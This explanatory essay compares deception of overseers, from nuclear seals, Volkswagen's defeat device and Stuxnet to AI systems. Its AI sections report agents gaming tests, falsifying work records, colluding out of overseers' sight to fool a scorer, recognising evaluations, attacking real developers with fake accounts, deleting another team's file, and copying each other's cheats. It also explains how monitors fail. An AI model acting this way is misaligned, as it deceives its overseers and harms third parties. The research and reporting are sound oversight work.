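An anti-evidence seal works only if it detects the opening. As with an ordinary seal, a thief may be able to bypass it by cutting through the back wall of the container, leaving the secret intact. The claim that these seals are much more secure comes from their inventors, and by the team's own argument someone else should try to break them. Johnston and colleagues recommended giving that work to hackers, "smart alecks" and "trouble makers", and warned organisations not to retaliate against them for what they found. Johnston later led a team of the same name at Argonne National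 Laboratory near Chicago, which described its method as devising ways to defeat physical security and then developing countermeasures.

### Do cameras and accounts make up for weak seals?

A defender of the IAEA can reply that it often pairs a seal with a camera and also checks the accounts. At every plant that handles more than a threshold amount of loose nuclear material, such as powder or liquid, the agency compares the operator's declarations with its own measurements to see whether any is missing. Someone who can defeat a seal in 43 seconds might do it between two camera pictures, but moving a heavy cask would take longer.

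This is a good reply as long as the other equipment is harder to deceive than the seal, which Johnston and colleagues doubted. They had found that many other security and monitoring devices had either no tamper detection or a remarkably unsophisticated form of it, and they believed that much surveillance and radiation equipment was highly vulnerable to spoofing. This part of their case is weaker because they gave no figures for those devices to match their results for seals.

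In 2005 they also complained that the IAEA did little or no background checking on its employees, including those who processed and interpreted inspection data. A corrupt employee in the right job could make several good instruments useless at once.

### How the IAEA authenticates its equipment now

For more than 50 years, the IAEA's standard seal was a small metal cap that staff checked at headquarters. The IAEA once reported handling more than 15,000 a year. The main drawback was the delay, since an inspector at the container could not tell whether the seal was sound. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes the search for a replacement as balancing cost, security and ease of use.

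By August 2025, the IAEA was gradually replacing the metal cap with a seal that inspectors can verify on the spot. It had also begun to replace its fibre-loop electronic seal with a new model, which was in use at eight facilities in four states. The old model already resembled Johnston's proposal in one respect, since it erased its keys after a break-in. At some stores, the agency has installed laser curtains that detect anyone entering the area, instead of sealing every cask.

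For other equipment, IAEA guidance is to design authentication in from the start, because adding it later is expensive and may be impossible. The main unit, sensors and cables all need tamper-indicating enclosures. The equipment should monitor itself for tampering if possible, and inspectors must seal it whenever an adversary could reach it.

The IAEA also controls when operators see its data. Under a system it introduced in 2009, the operator or state first sends an encrypted declaration. The system releases the data the agency has agreed to share only after checking this declaration, so the operator can't see the readings first and adjust its declaration to match.

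The IAEA reported that its cameras, detectors and electronic seals were available more than 99.9% of the time in 2024–25. This figure measures breakdowns, so a successfully spoofed camera would count as working. *Cybersecurity Assessment Methodology for International Safeguards* warns that features added to newer equipment, such as Bluetooth and satellite positioning, give attackers new routes. It also notes that the IAEA's guidance on cyber threats to nuclear facilities did not specifically cover safeguards equipment.

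### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Volkswagen cheated on the American exhaust test without needing to tamper with the regulator's laboratory instruments, which measured the exhaust correctly. The official test takes place on rollers in a laboratory, where the car follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test and turned the full emissions controls on only during testing, as the federal regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency, explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases that help form smog.

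The researchers who exposed the difference were not looking for fraud. Tests in Europe had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the legal limit on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a group at West Virginia University. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the group, the ICCT wanted to use diesel cars sold in America to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. The group proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

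Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable analysers to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). Two of the cars also took the official test at the laboratory of the state regulator, the California Air Resources Board. The limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The report called the cars A, B and C, and WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters, A and B, as Volkswagens.

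| Test | Car A (g/km) | Car B (g/km) | Car C (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles area | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | Not tested |
| City, San Francisco | Not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

The Volkswagens emitted 20 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. If anything, they should have emitted less, because the road tests began with warm engines, while the laboratory test includes a cold start, when diesel cars emit most.

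The study's design ruled out several innocent explanations. The researchers ran the portable analyser alongside the laboratory's instruments on car B, and it read slightly low, at 0.015 grams per kilometre against the laboratory's 0.018, so it could not account for a result 20 times too high. They had also checked every car for fault codes. Car C used the same type of exhaust treatment as car B and stayed close to the limit on most routes, so neither the roads nor the technology made high emissions inevitable.

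The results did not prove that anyone had cheated, though. Car C emitted almost ten times the limit in the hills. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres to Seattle and back, car B averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches with the cruise control on. Thompson and colleagues suggested technical causes for car B's emissions, such as a catalyst that was too small, or a setting that saved exhaust fluid so that drivers could refill less often. They took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that the two Volkswagens had no malfunction, and warned that three cars were too few to support general conclusions.

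Regulators took another 16 months to establish the cause. Volkswagen offered a voluntary recall in December 2014, but when California tested the repaired cars the following year, they still emitted well above the limit. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests. The allegations covered four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

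American regulators had tested older cars as well as new ones, but on the same kind of rollers. Repeating the test made the result look more reliable, even though the cars' software was still responding to the same conditions. Designers of AI tests face a similar difficulty, because some AI models detect when they are being tested.

Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to carmakers to say it was adding checks for such software to its testing, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Christopher Grundler, who ran the agency's transport office, told reporters that the carmakers did not need to know what the checks were.

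Before the scandal, a European Commission working group had already considered randomly generated laboratory tests and road tests with portable analysers. ICCT (2014) supported its case for road testing with data from 15 diesel cars and more than 140 hours of driving. From September 2017, new car models in the European Union also had to pass a road test, though at first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

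### Normal readings at Natanz

In June 2010 a Belarusian security company investigating a customer's faulty computers in Iran found a malicious program, later named Stuxnet. The German consultant Ralph Langner and analysts at the American company Symantec examined it. They concluded that it was built to sabotage centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, and that its target was almost certainly the Iranian plant at Natanz. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged responsibility.

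Stuxnet infected the controllers, the small industrial computers that run the machinery, and made the centrifuges run in ways that could damage them. It also recorded readings from normal operation and replayed them during an attack, so the operators' screens showed a plant running well. Here the operators were the overseers, and the deceiver was an outsider who had taken over the equipment between them and their machines.

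A controller in such a plant tells the machine what to do and passes the sensor readings to the screen. An attacker who takes control of it can make the screen show normal values while the machine is breaking up. A second screen or an automatic alarm would not help if it got its readings from the same controller. Encrypting the link to the screen would prove that the readings came from the controller and that nobody had changed them on the way, but the controller would have falsified them before sending them.

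Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that something is wrong with a centrifuge. A working display would look normal 99% of the time if the centrifuge were healthy and 5% of the time if it were not, so after a normal reading the operator could reasonably lower the 10% to about 0.6%. If a compromised display would look normal in either case, the chance is still 10% after a normal reading. An operator who trusted that display would therefore be much more confident that the centrifuge was healthy than one who had no display.

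An independent measurement would have needed a separate route from the machine to a person. A speed or vibration sensor with its own power supply, cable and display would have shown the centrifuges behaving abnormally while the main screen showed nothing unusual. The operators could have noticed the difference without knowing anything about the malicious program. They would still have had to find out which reading was wrong, and the sensor might not have been independent if technicians had set it up from an infected computer.

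Such a check does not have to cover every machine. Natanz had about 9,000 centrifuges. If an attack affected 1,000 of them, sensors on 30 randomly chosen machines would have about a 97% chance of covering at least one affected machine.

The IAEA's cameras in the plant did not depend on the controllers. *The Washington Post* reported in 2011 that they had recorded workers removing large numbers of centrifuges over several months. David Albright's institute estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010. Stuxnet may have broken many of these, but Iran's centrifuges often failed anyway, so nobody outside the plant can say how many. The operators knew that machines were breaking, but the false readings made it harder for them to find out why.

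### The device, the test and the data path

| Case | Where the deception happened | What still worked properly | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | The device | The inspection routine | A secret that the seal erases on opening, or a second type of device |
| Volkswagen | The test conditions | The exhaust analysers | Measurements in ordinary driving |
| Stuxnet | The data path | The sensors and the screens | A sensor with its own route to the operator |

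A remedy for one of these attacks may do nothing against another. A tamper-proof exhaust analyser would have given Volkswagen the same passing result, because the exhaust really was clean during the test. Surprise checks would not have helped the operators at Natanz if they had used the same screens. A tamper-evident seal on a centrifuge controller might show that someone had opened the casing, but malicious software can infect the controller without anyone touching it.

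The attacks also differ in how easily the overseer can find them by examining its own equipment. An attacked seal may carry faint marks that a trained inspector with time and a good microscope might find. Engineers can search a controller for code that should not be there, but they first need a reason to look. No examination of the regulators' laboratory would have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the software responsible was in the car.

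In all three cases, the attacker could prepare against a known target. Johnston's team could practise on copies of a seal, Volkswagen's engineers knew the speed pattern used in the official test, and Stuxnet's developers evidently had detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz. Secrecy would make this preparation harder, but regulators have good reasons to publish their tests, because a company needs to know what it must achieve and should be able to challenge an unfair result. An overseer can partly combine secrecy with openness by publishing the emissions limit and the range of conditions in which it applies, then choosing the route, day and car at random.

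## What AI systems have done to tests and measurements

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the exhaust test. Some AI models now recognise tests, or interfere with how people measure their work, although nobody programmed them to. In 2023, researchers built the first large set of problems for detecting such interference, which they still saw mainly as a danger from future models.

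### The diamond in the vault

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to give the illusion of a good result. Its best-known example is a short computer program in which a "protector" and a "robber" each act on a vault that holds a diamond. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether a list of the contents includes a diamond.

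In one tampered case, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and alters the vault so that it always reports a diamond's shine and lists a diamond. The robber then takes the real diamond. All three measurements still indicate a diamond, but the vault holds only the rock. The rock is a decoy for the hardness measurement, and the other two measurements are spoofed.

The detector has to distinguish these fakes from cases in which the diamond is really there. It learns from 5,000 "trusted" programs, simple enough to rule out tampering, and 20,000 "untrusted" ones that may include it, with no labels showing which are fakes. Half of the untrusted programs have three positive measurements: 40% with a diamond and 10% without. An overseer who accepted every case with three positive measurements would therefore be wrong one time in five.

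The other three datasets have the same structure.

| Dataset | What the measurements check | How they can all mislead | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and a list of contents | The diamond is gone but the readings remain | 25,000 |
| Generated stories | What an auditor learns about a fictional AI's profits from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The AI in the story plans to fool the auditor | 3,825 |
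| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains joy, predictions and a film reference | Other rewriting rules add similar features | 5,313 |
| Function correctness | Whether a piece of code passes its tests | The code passes but is wrong | 113,560 |

Roger and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Suppose a detector rates three real successes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fakes 0.7 and 0.3. It rates the real success higher in five of the six possible pairs, so it scores 0.83.

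The method that did best on the stories started with cases where the measurements disagreed. If the bank's website shows a profit but the transactions do not, something has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers trained a detector to recognise the traces these disagreements leave inside a language model, then looked for the same traces where all the measurements agreed. The method therefore depends on successful tampering leaving traces like those of failed tampering.

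On the diamond problem, four methods beat the simple ones but fell short of a detector trained on the true answers. On the stories, the best method was far from perfect, and some simple methods did worse than guessing. Gains on the text dataset were also modest. On code, the simple methods did better than the sophisticated ones, and no method came close to solving the problem.

These results came from small models and artificial examples. No AI system was trying to get past the detectors, so the task was easier in one important respect than catching a real deceiver.

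### What has improved since 2023

Researchers have since tried detectors that look for unusual activity inside a model without having to understand what it means. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many versions on models deliberately trained to behave oddly in certain contexts. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) points out that such detectors are also vulnerable because an adversary can disguise a model's internal activity. It proposes estimating how training examples influence the model's output instead.

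A bigger change is that evaluators can now study real tampering by AI agents instead of having to invent it. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in a series of steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used an AI monitor to read the records of agents taking cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but warns that the monitor may still miss cases.

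Asking the models was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Most current models produce written reasoning as they work, but these models' reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. By contrast, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that in 97% of cheating episodes on 20 small coding tasks, the model's reasoning mentioned a conflict with the rules. In 35%, it discussed whether anyone would catch the cheating. Written reasoning can therefore be very informative, but an overseer should not take the absence of any mention of cheating as a sign of honesty.

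Tampering may also affect more than one task. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that rewrite the software around them, including parts that later versions inherit. A false measurement introduced in one version can then make every later version look better than it is.

Detection has improved most where people and software can read a full record of what an agent did. No general method yet exists for the original problem, which is finding a fake when every measurement agrees and the record looks normal.

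### Can models tell a test from real use?

Researchers can check whether a model recognizes tests by asking it whether a record comes from a test, searching its reasoning for remarks about tests, or examining its internal activity. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used the first method on 12 models, with 413 records from tests and 333 from real use.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on the same kind of scale as the diamond detectors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. All 12 predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may well score higher.

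Such scores depend partly on how researchers ask. Questions that worked well with one model could do little better than chance with another. All the models also tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as less test-like. Li and colleagues therefore chose questions separately for each model and corrected for who had written the conversations.

Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted. The second kind of evidence usually comes from remarks in a model's reasoning, and the rates vary widely:

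| Model or study | Where researchers looked | Remarks about being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo Research's tests for scheming | Up to one-third of runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At different stages of training | From 20% up to 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One alignment test | About 9% |

Li and colleagues summarise the first two results. The third comes from Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with a model, as cited in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its own tests. These figures do not form a trend, because the tests differed too much. They are also minimums, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Li and colleagues cite models that wrote no reasoning and mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, with no clear sign that they were unaware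 of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that counting such remarks may be unreliable.

Li and colleagues cite several experiments that bear on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. When researchers altered the internal activity linked to recognising tests, safety-relevant behaviour changed as well. *The Evaluation Differential* raises a related doubt about training meant to stop models from acting covertly. The training reduced covert acts but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the reduction may have come from models recognising the tests.

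Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests. If it cheated whenever it thought a task was real, it would cheat in 10% of tests and 80% of real tasks. These numbers are invented, and a real model would probably switch less consistently, but even a partial switch would make tests understate how often it cheats on real tasks.

### When the test reached real people

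Models can also mistake the real world for a test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. AISI had given them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. It counted 19 instances of such action on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to its technical paper, as quoted by Willison.

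In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI knew of no resulting harm. The model's reasoning at one point described GitHub, which hosted the project, as "genuinely real", but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model apparently decided the developers were part of the test.

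That confusion about the setting cannot fully explain the attack. AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which it published in October. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so its stated judgement was a poor guide to its actions.

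Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. The drop could be due to better behaviour or to better recognition of tests, and an overseer would need to know which.

### How often models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging each model's rate over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

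| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

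Greater capability evidently does not make cheating unavoidable, since some of the strongest models cheat least. Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. These rates also include misconduct other than false measurements. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, which was a serious breach of its authority but did not falsify a reading.

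Gray Swan sensibly keeps its problems private so that developers do not train models on them, but a model might still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as artificial. A low rate is therefore good evidence of how a model behaves in these tests, but less so of how it behaves elsewhere.

Measured cheating rates also depend on how carefully someone checks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes came from cheating, leaving an honest solve rate of 26.1%. An earlier audit by the American standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of records from the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and records, so checking methods may explain only part of the gap. NIST warned that its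 review could have missed cases.

Stricter instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under them, and eight still passed dishonestly under the strictest version. Some of the remaining cheating used a different method, so a monitor designed around the most common one would have missed it.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is much less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. Its software classified 87 as reports of falsified metrics and 45 as reports of tampering with tests. Nobody verified the complaints, and they can't be used to calculate a rate because the number of tasks that went well is unknown.

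### How one agent's cheating spreads to others

Most of these studies tested agents one at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could see each other's work. The 17 experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct answer could pass. The rules prohibited agents from working around it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

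In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams whose shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Even with nobody to copy, cheating rose from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68 when agents read a single sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests.

Vaid then had another AI review the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, almost all labelled as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

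The pattern also appeared in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents gave warnings, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. But warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

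These results have limited reach. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. But within a single conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more than twice as likely to cheat on the next problem as agents that had seen an empty record.

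The main lesson for an overseer that uses AI monitors is that adding monitors may give little extra protection unless they work independently. Suppose three AI monitors check the same false declaration, and each would wrongly pass it 7% of the time. If they worked independently, all three would pass it about once in 2,900 cases. Now suppose the second and third monitors can see the first one's result, and when the first wrongly passes the declaration, each of them does the same 94% of the time. All three would then pass it about once in 16 cases.

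Those figures are based on Vaid's rates for programming, and nobody has shown that monitors would copy each other as readily. Still, a shared record could cause several monitors to fail in the same way. An overseer could reduce the risk by having each monitor reach a finding before it sees the others' work, and by using models that do not all respond to bad examples in the same way. Vaid also suggests testing whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop others from copying it.

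### Gaming a score or deceiving an overseer

An agent that exploits a flaw in its grading to pass a task is gaming a score. A sustained plan to deceive an overseer would involve maintaining a false picture over time and adapting it to what the overseer learned, for some purpose beyond the next score. Better grading may remove the reason to game a test, but a system with such a plan could adjust to the new grading.

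Most of the evidence is of AI systems gaming tests. Vaid's agents put their cheats in code that a reviewer could read, and they rarely worked around the test without some prompting. AISI uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is harder to classify. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Over several days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to fool the automated scorer. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

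The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work, because they believed that the scorer would read them. As far as the investigators knew, no such check existed. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 records that the investigators examined contained false entries, all on a small scale. The exact share is uncertain because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

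The agents' effort was organised, lasted for days and included deliberate falsification of evidence, so it was more than a lucky exploit of a badly written test. But their common aim was still to pass the test, so the incident is best described as a sustained attempt to deceive a monitor for the sake of a score. It shows that the two categories can overlap.

Evidence of longer-term plans against human overseers is weaker. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested four models for sabotage while they worked as coding assistants on safety research. It found no confirmed case, although two of the models often refused to help with some of the work. Those models are now old, and they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. Known cases include frequent gaming of tests and at least one organised attempt to falsify evidence, but none in which an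 AI system deceived its human overseers over a long period for an aim of its own.

### Satellite images made with AI

People can also use AI to falsify measurements. During Iran's war with the United States and Israel in March 2026, the newspaper *Tehran Times* posted "before and after" satellite images that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Researchers found that someone had made the picture of the damage by using AI to alter an older Google Earth image of an American base in Bahrain. Parked cars stood in exactly the same places in both images.

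Exposing the forgery depended on an archive that the forger did not control, as did exposing North Korea's buried storey in 1992. A more careful forger could have moved the cars, but could not have changed the pictures that other satellite operators already held of both bases. The exposure did not settle what had happened to the radar, since a false picture can accompany a true claim. Settling that required a genuine image of the right place, taken after the reported strike.

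An overseer with its own satellite can authenticate the images it receives, but one that relies on pictures posted online has to establish each picture's place, date and source before using it as evidence.

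## How much harder deception becomes with more kinds of sensor

The forger of the Bahrain picture could alter one image, but not the archives that exposed it. R. V. Jones, the British scientific intelligence chief, thought deceivers in general face this problem. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a talk he gave at the CIA in 1993, he compared an intelligence service to a head that learns about the world through sight, sound, smell and touch. A deceiver has to block these senses or feed them false signals, and the signals should agree with one another.

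Jones advised the side trying to detect deception to use more channels, in the hope that the deceiver would miss one, and to collect more detail through each channel until a false signal no longer matched a true one. A thermometer that reports once a day is easy to imitate with an invented number. If it reports every second, a forger also has to reproduce the small fluctuations of a working machine.

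He had worked out part of this from telephone hoaxes, in which the victim has only a voice to go on. In December 1943 the American chiefs of staff suspected that he had fallen for a hoax himself, and that Germany had planted the evidence for the V-1, its flying bomb, to divert effort from the Normandy landings. They sent a Princeton mathematician, H. P. Robertson, to examine everything Jones had, and by Jones's account it took less than an hour to convince him that the evidence was genuine. Jones's wartime sources included agents, decrypted messages and aerial photographs, and a hoaxer would have had to make them all agree.

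This is one success, and the account comes from Jones, whose own work was in doubt. He also warned his audience that lessons from his small wartime organisation might not apply to one as large as theirs.

### When the deceiver controls several channels

According to a history published by the CIA, its research office had no experts on deception methods in the late 1970s, so it hired consultants, who identified ten maxims. One of the *Deception Maxims* (1980) repeats Jones's point that deception gets harder as the target gains channels, but adds that, within limits, the target is more likely to believe the story if the deceiver controls more of those channels.

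Suppose an overseer thinks a building is equally likely to be a factory or a weapons plant. An honest channel would report "factory" for 90% of factories and 20% of weapons plants. One such report raises the probability of a factory to 82%, and three raise it to 99%. If the deceiver controls all three channels, the reports would be the same whatever the building was, and the probability should stay at 50%.

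Now a fourth channel, which the deceiver does not control, correctly reports a weapons plant. An overseer who weighs all four reports equally will still think a factory is 92% likely, and may dismiss the true report as an error.

Jones's rule and the maxim are therefore compatible. An extra honest channel helps if the overseer investigates whenever one channel disagrees with the rest, but much less if the overseer goes along with the majority.

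### The arithmetic of more channels

If an overseer investigates every disagreement between channels, a deceiver has to fool all of them. When the deceiver has a probability q of fooling each channel, and fooling one doesn't change the chance of fooling another, the probability of fooling all n is qⁿ. Even five poor channels, each with q = 0.8, reduce the deceiver's chance of success from 80% with one channel to 33%.

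Real channels often share a weakness. Let c be the probability of a common failure that defeats every channel. If the deceiver otherwise fools each of n channels independently with probability q, it succeeds with probability c + (1 − c)qⁿ. When c is 0.3 and q is 0.8, the deceiver has a 53% chance of fooling five channels, and adding more channels can't bring that chance below 30%.

The table uses the same invented values of q and c. The last column assumes that each channel also falsely flags 5% of honest parties.

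| Channels | Deception succeeds, no common failure | Deception succeeds, 30% common failure | At least one false alarm about an honest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 86% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 75% | 10% |
| 3 | 51% | 66% | 14% |
| 5 | 33% | 53% | 23% |
| 10 | 11% | 38% | 40% |
| 20 | 1% | 31% | 64% |

Making each channel harder to fool can help more than adding channels. Without a common failure, a deceiver who has a 50% chance of fooling each of three channels has a 12.5% chance of fooling them all, slightly less than with nine channels at q = 0.8. Beyond a certain point, removing shared weaknesses also helps more than adding sensors. With ten channels, halving the chance of a common failure, c, from 0.3 to 0.15 would cut the deceiver's chance of success from 38% to 24%, which no number of extra channels could achieve while c stayed at 0.3.

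Adding a weak channel makes deception only slightly harder. In the 1967 American test, inspectors with X-ray plates still accepted 38% of the fake weapons, and they missed about 96% of the falsified laboratory operations. If those two checks were independent, a cheat who had to pass both would succeed about 37% of the time, barely below the 38% for X-rays alone.

Failures shared by several sensors take many forms, such as the CIA's 1962 rule that photographs had to confirm human reports, or the infected controllers at Natanz. Jones described a subtler case, in which a source who knows too much about what headquarters believes may unconsciously slant later reports to match.

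The formula overstates the deceiver's chance of success in one respect, because it leaves out comparisons between channels. A false photograph and a false heat reading might each be convincing alone but show a furnace running on different days. Five channels make ten pairs to compare, and a deceiver has to keep all ten consistent. In another respect the formula understates the deceiver's chance, because a deceiver who knows what the channels are can work on the hardest one until q rises. By contrast, North Korea let inspectors wipe its glove boxes because it did not know what the dust could reveal.

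### The cost of extra alarms

An overseer who investigates every alarm from five sensors will investigate 23% of honest parties. Waiting until two sensors agree cuts that to about 2%, but it also cuts the share of cheats who are investigated from 67% to 26%, barely more than the 20% that one sensor would catch alone.

The overseer does better to treat any single alarm as a reason to run a second, more accurate check. Suppose this check clears 90% of the honest parties it examines and confirms 80% of the cheats. False alarms again fall to about 2%, but the overseer now catches 54% of cheats. The second check might be a visit or a satellite image, and it has to be accurate enough and cheap enough to use on nearly a quarter of the honest parties as well as on the cheats that set off an alarm.

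More monitoring also needs more people, and Jones thought that if too many watch the same thing, each may assume in an emergency that someone else will act. Continuous watching is also tiring, and he blamed tired watchers for missing the German warships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* when they broke out of the French port of Brest in 1942.

### How many corrupted sensors an overseer can tolerate

Engineers have studied a harsher version of the problem, in which an attacker takes over some of a machine's sensors and can make them report anything. The engineers try to work out the machine's state, the set of numbers that describes its condition. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, proved that this is in general impossible once the attacker controls half or more of the sensors.

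Suppose a tank at 80 degrees has three thermometers. If an attacker controls one and makes it read 20, the overseer sees 80, 80 and 20. An overseer who knows that at most one thermometer is corrupt can conclude that the tank is at 80. If the attacker controls two, the readings could be 20, 20 and 80, and the same reasoning gives the wrong answer, 20. An overseer who suspects that two might be corrupt cannot tell which temperature is right.

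A monitor also can't reliably tell which sensors are correct when exactly half of them are corrupt. If two of four thermometers are corrupt, the readings might be 80, 80, 20 and 20, and either pair could be correct. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) explains the limit in the same way, since more than one state fits the same measurements.

An honest majority of sensors is necessary but not always sufficient for working out the true state. If an attacker may control s sensors, the overseer can be sure of working out the state exactly when any 2s sensors could be removed and the rest would still determine it. Suppose two sensors track a ship's position and a third measures only its speed. One position sensor puts the ship 100 kilometres from port and the other puts it 200 kilometres away, but both readings change at 20 kilometres an hour, matching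 the speed sensor. Only one of the three sensors is corrupt, yet the overseer cannot tell which position is right. With three position sensors, the overseer could have found the position from the two that matched and calculated the speed from how it changed. An overseer who wants to know where the ship is should therefore count only the sensors that measure its position.

The proof relies on strict assumptions: the overseer has an exact linear model of the machine's behavior and knows an upper limit on the number of corrupt sensors, the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, and the honest sensors make no errors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) deals with sensors that do make errors. In practice, these errors give an attacker some room to hide a small falsification. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019)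 extends the condition to attackers who also control some of the motors or valves that drive the machine. It also proves that, in its model, an overseer can recover the machine's state in exactly the cases where it can identify the attack.

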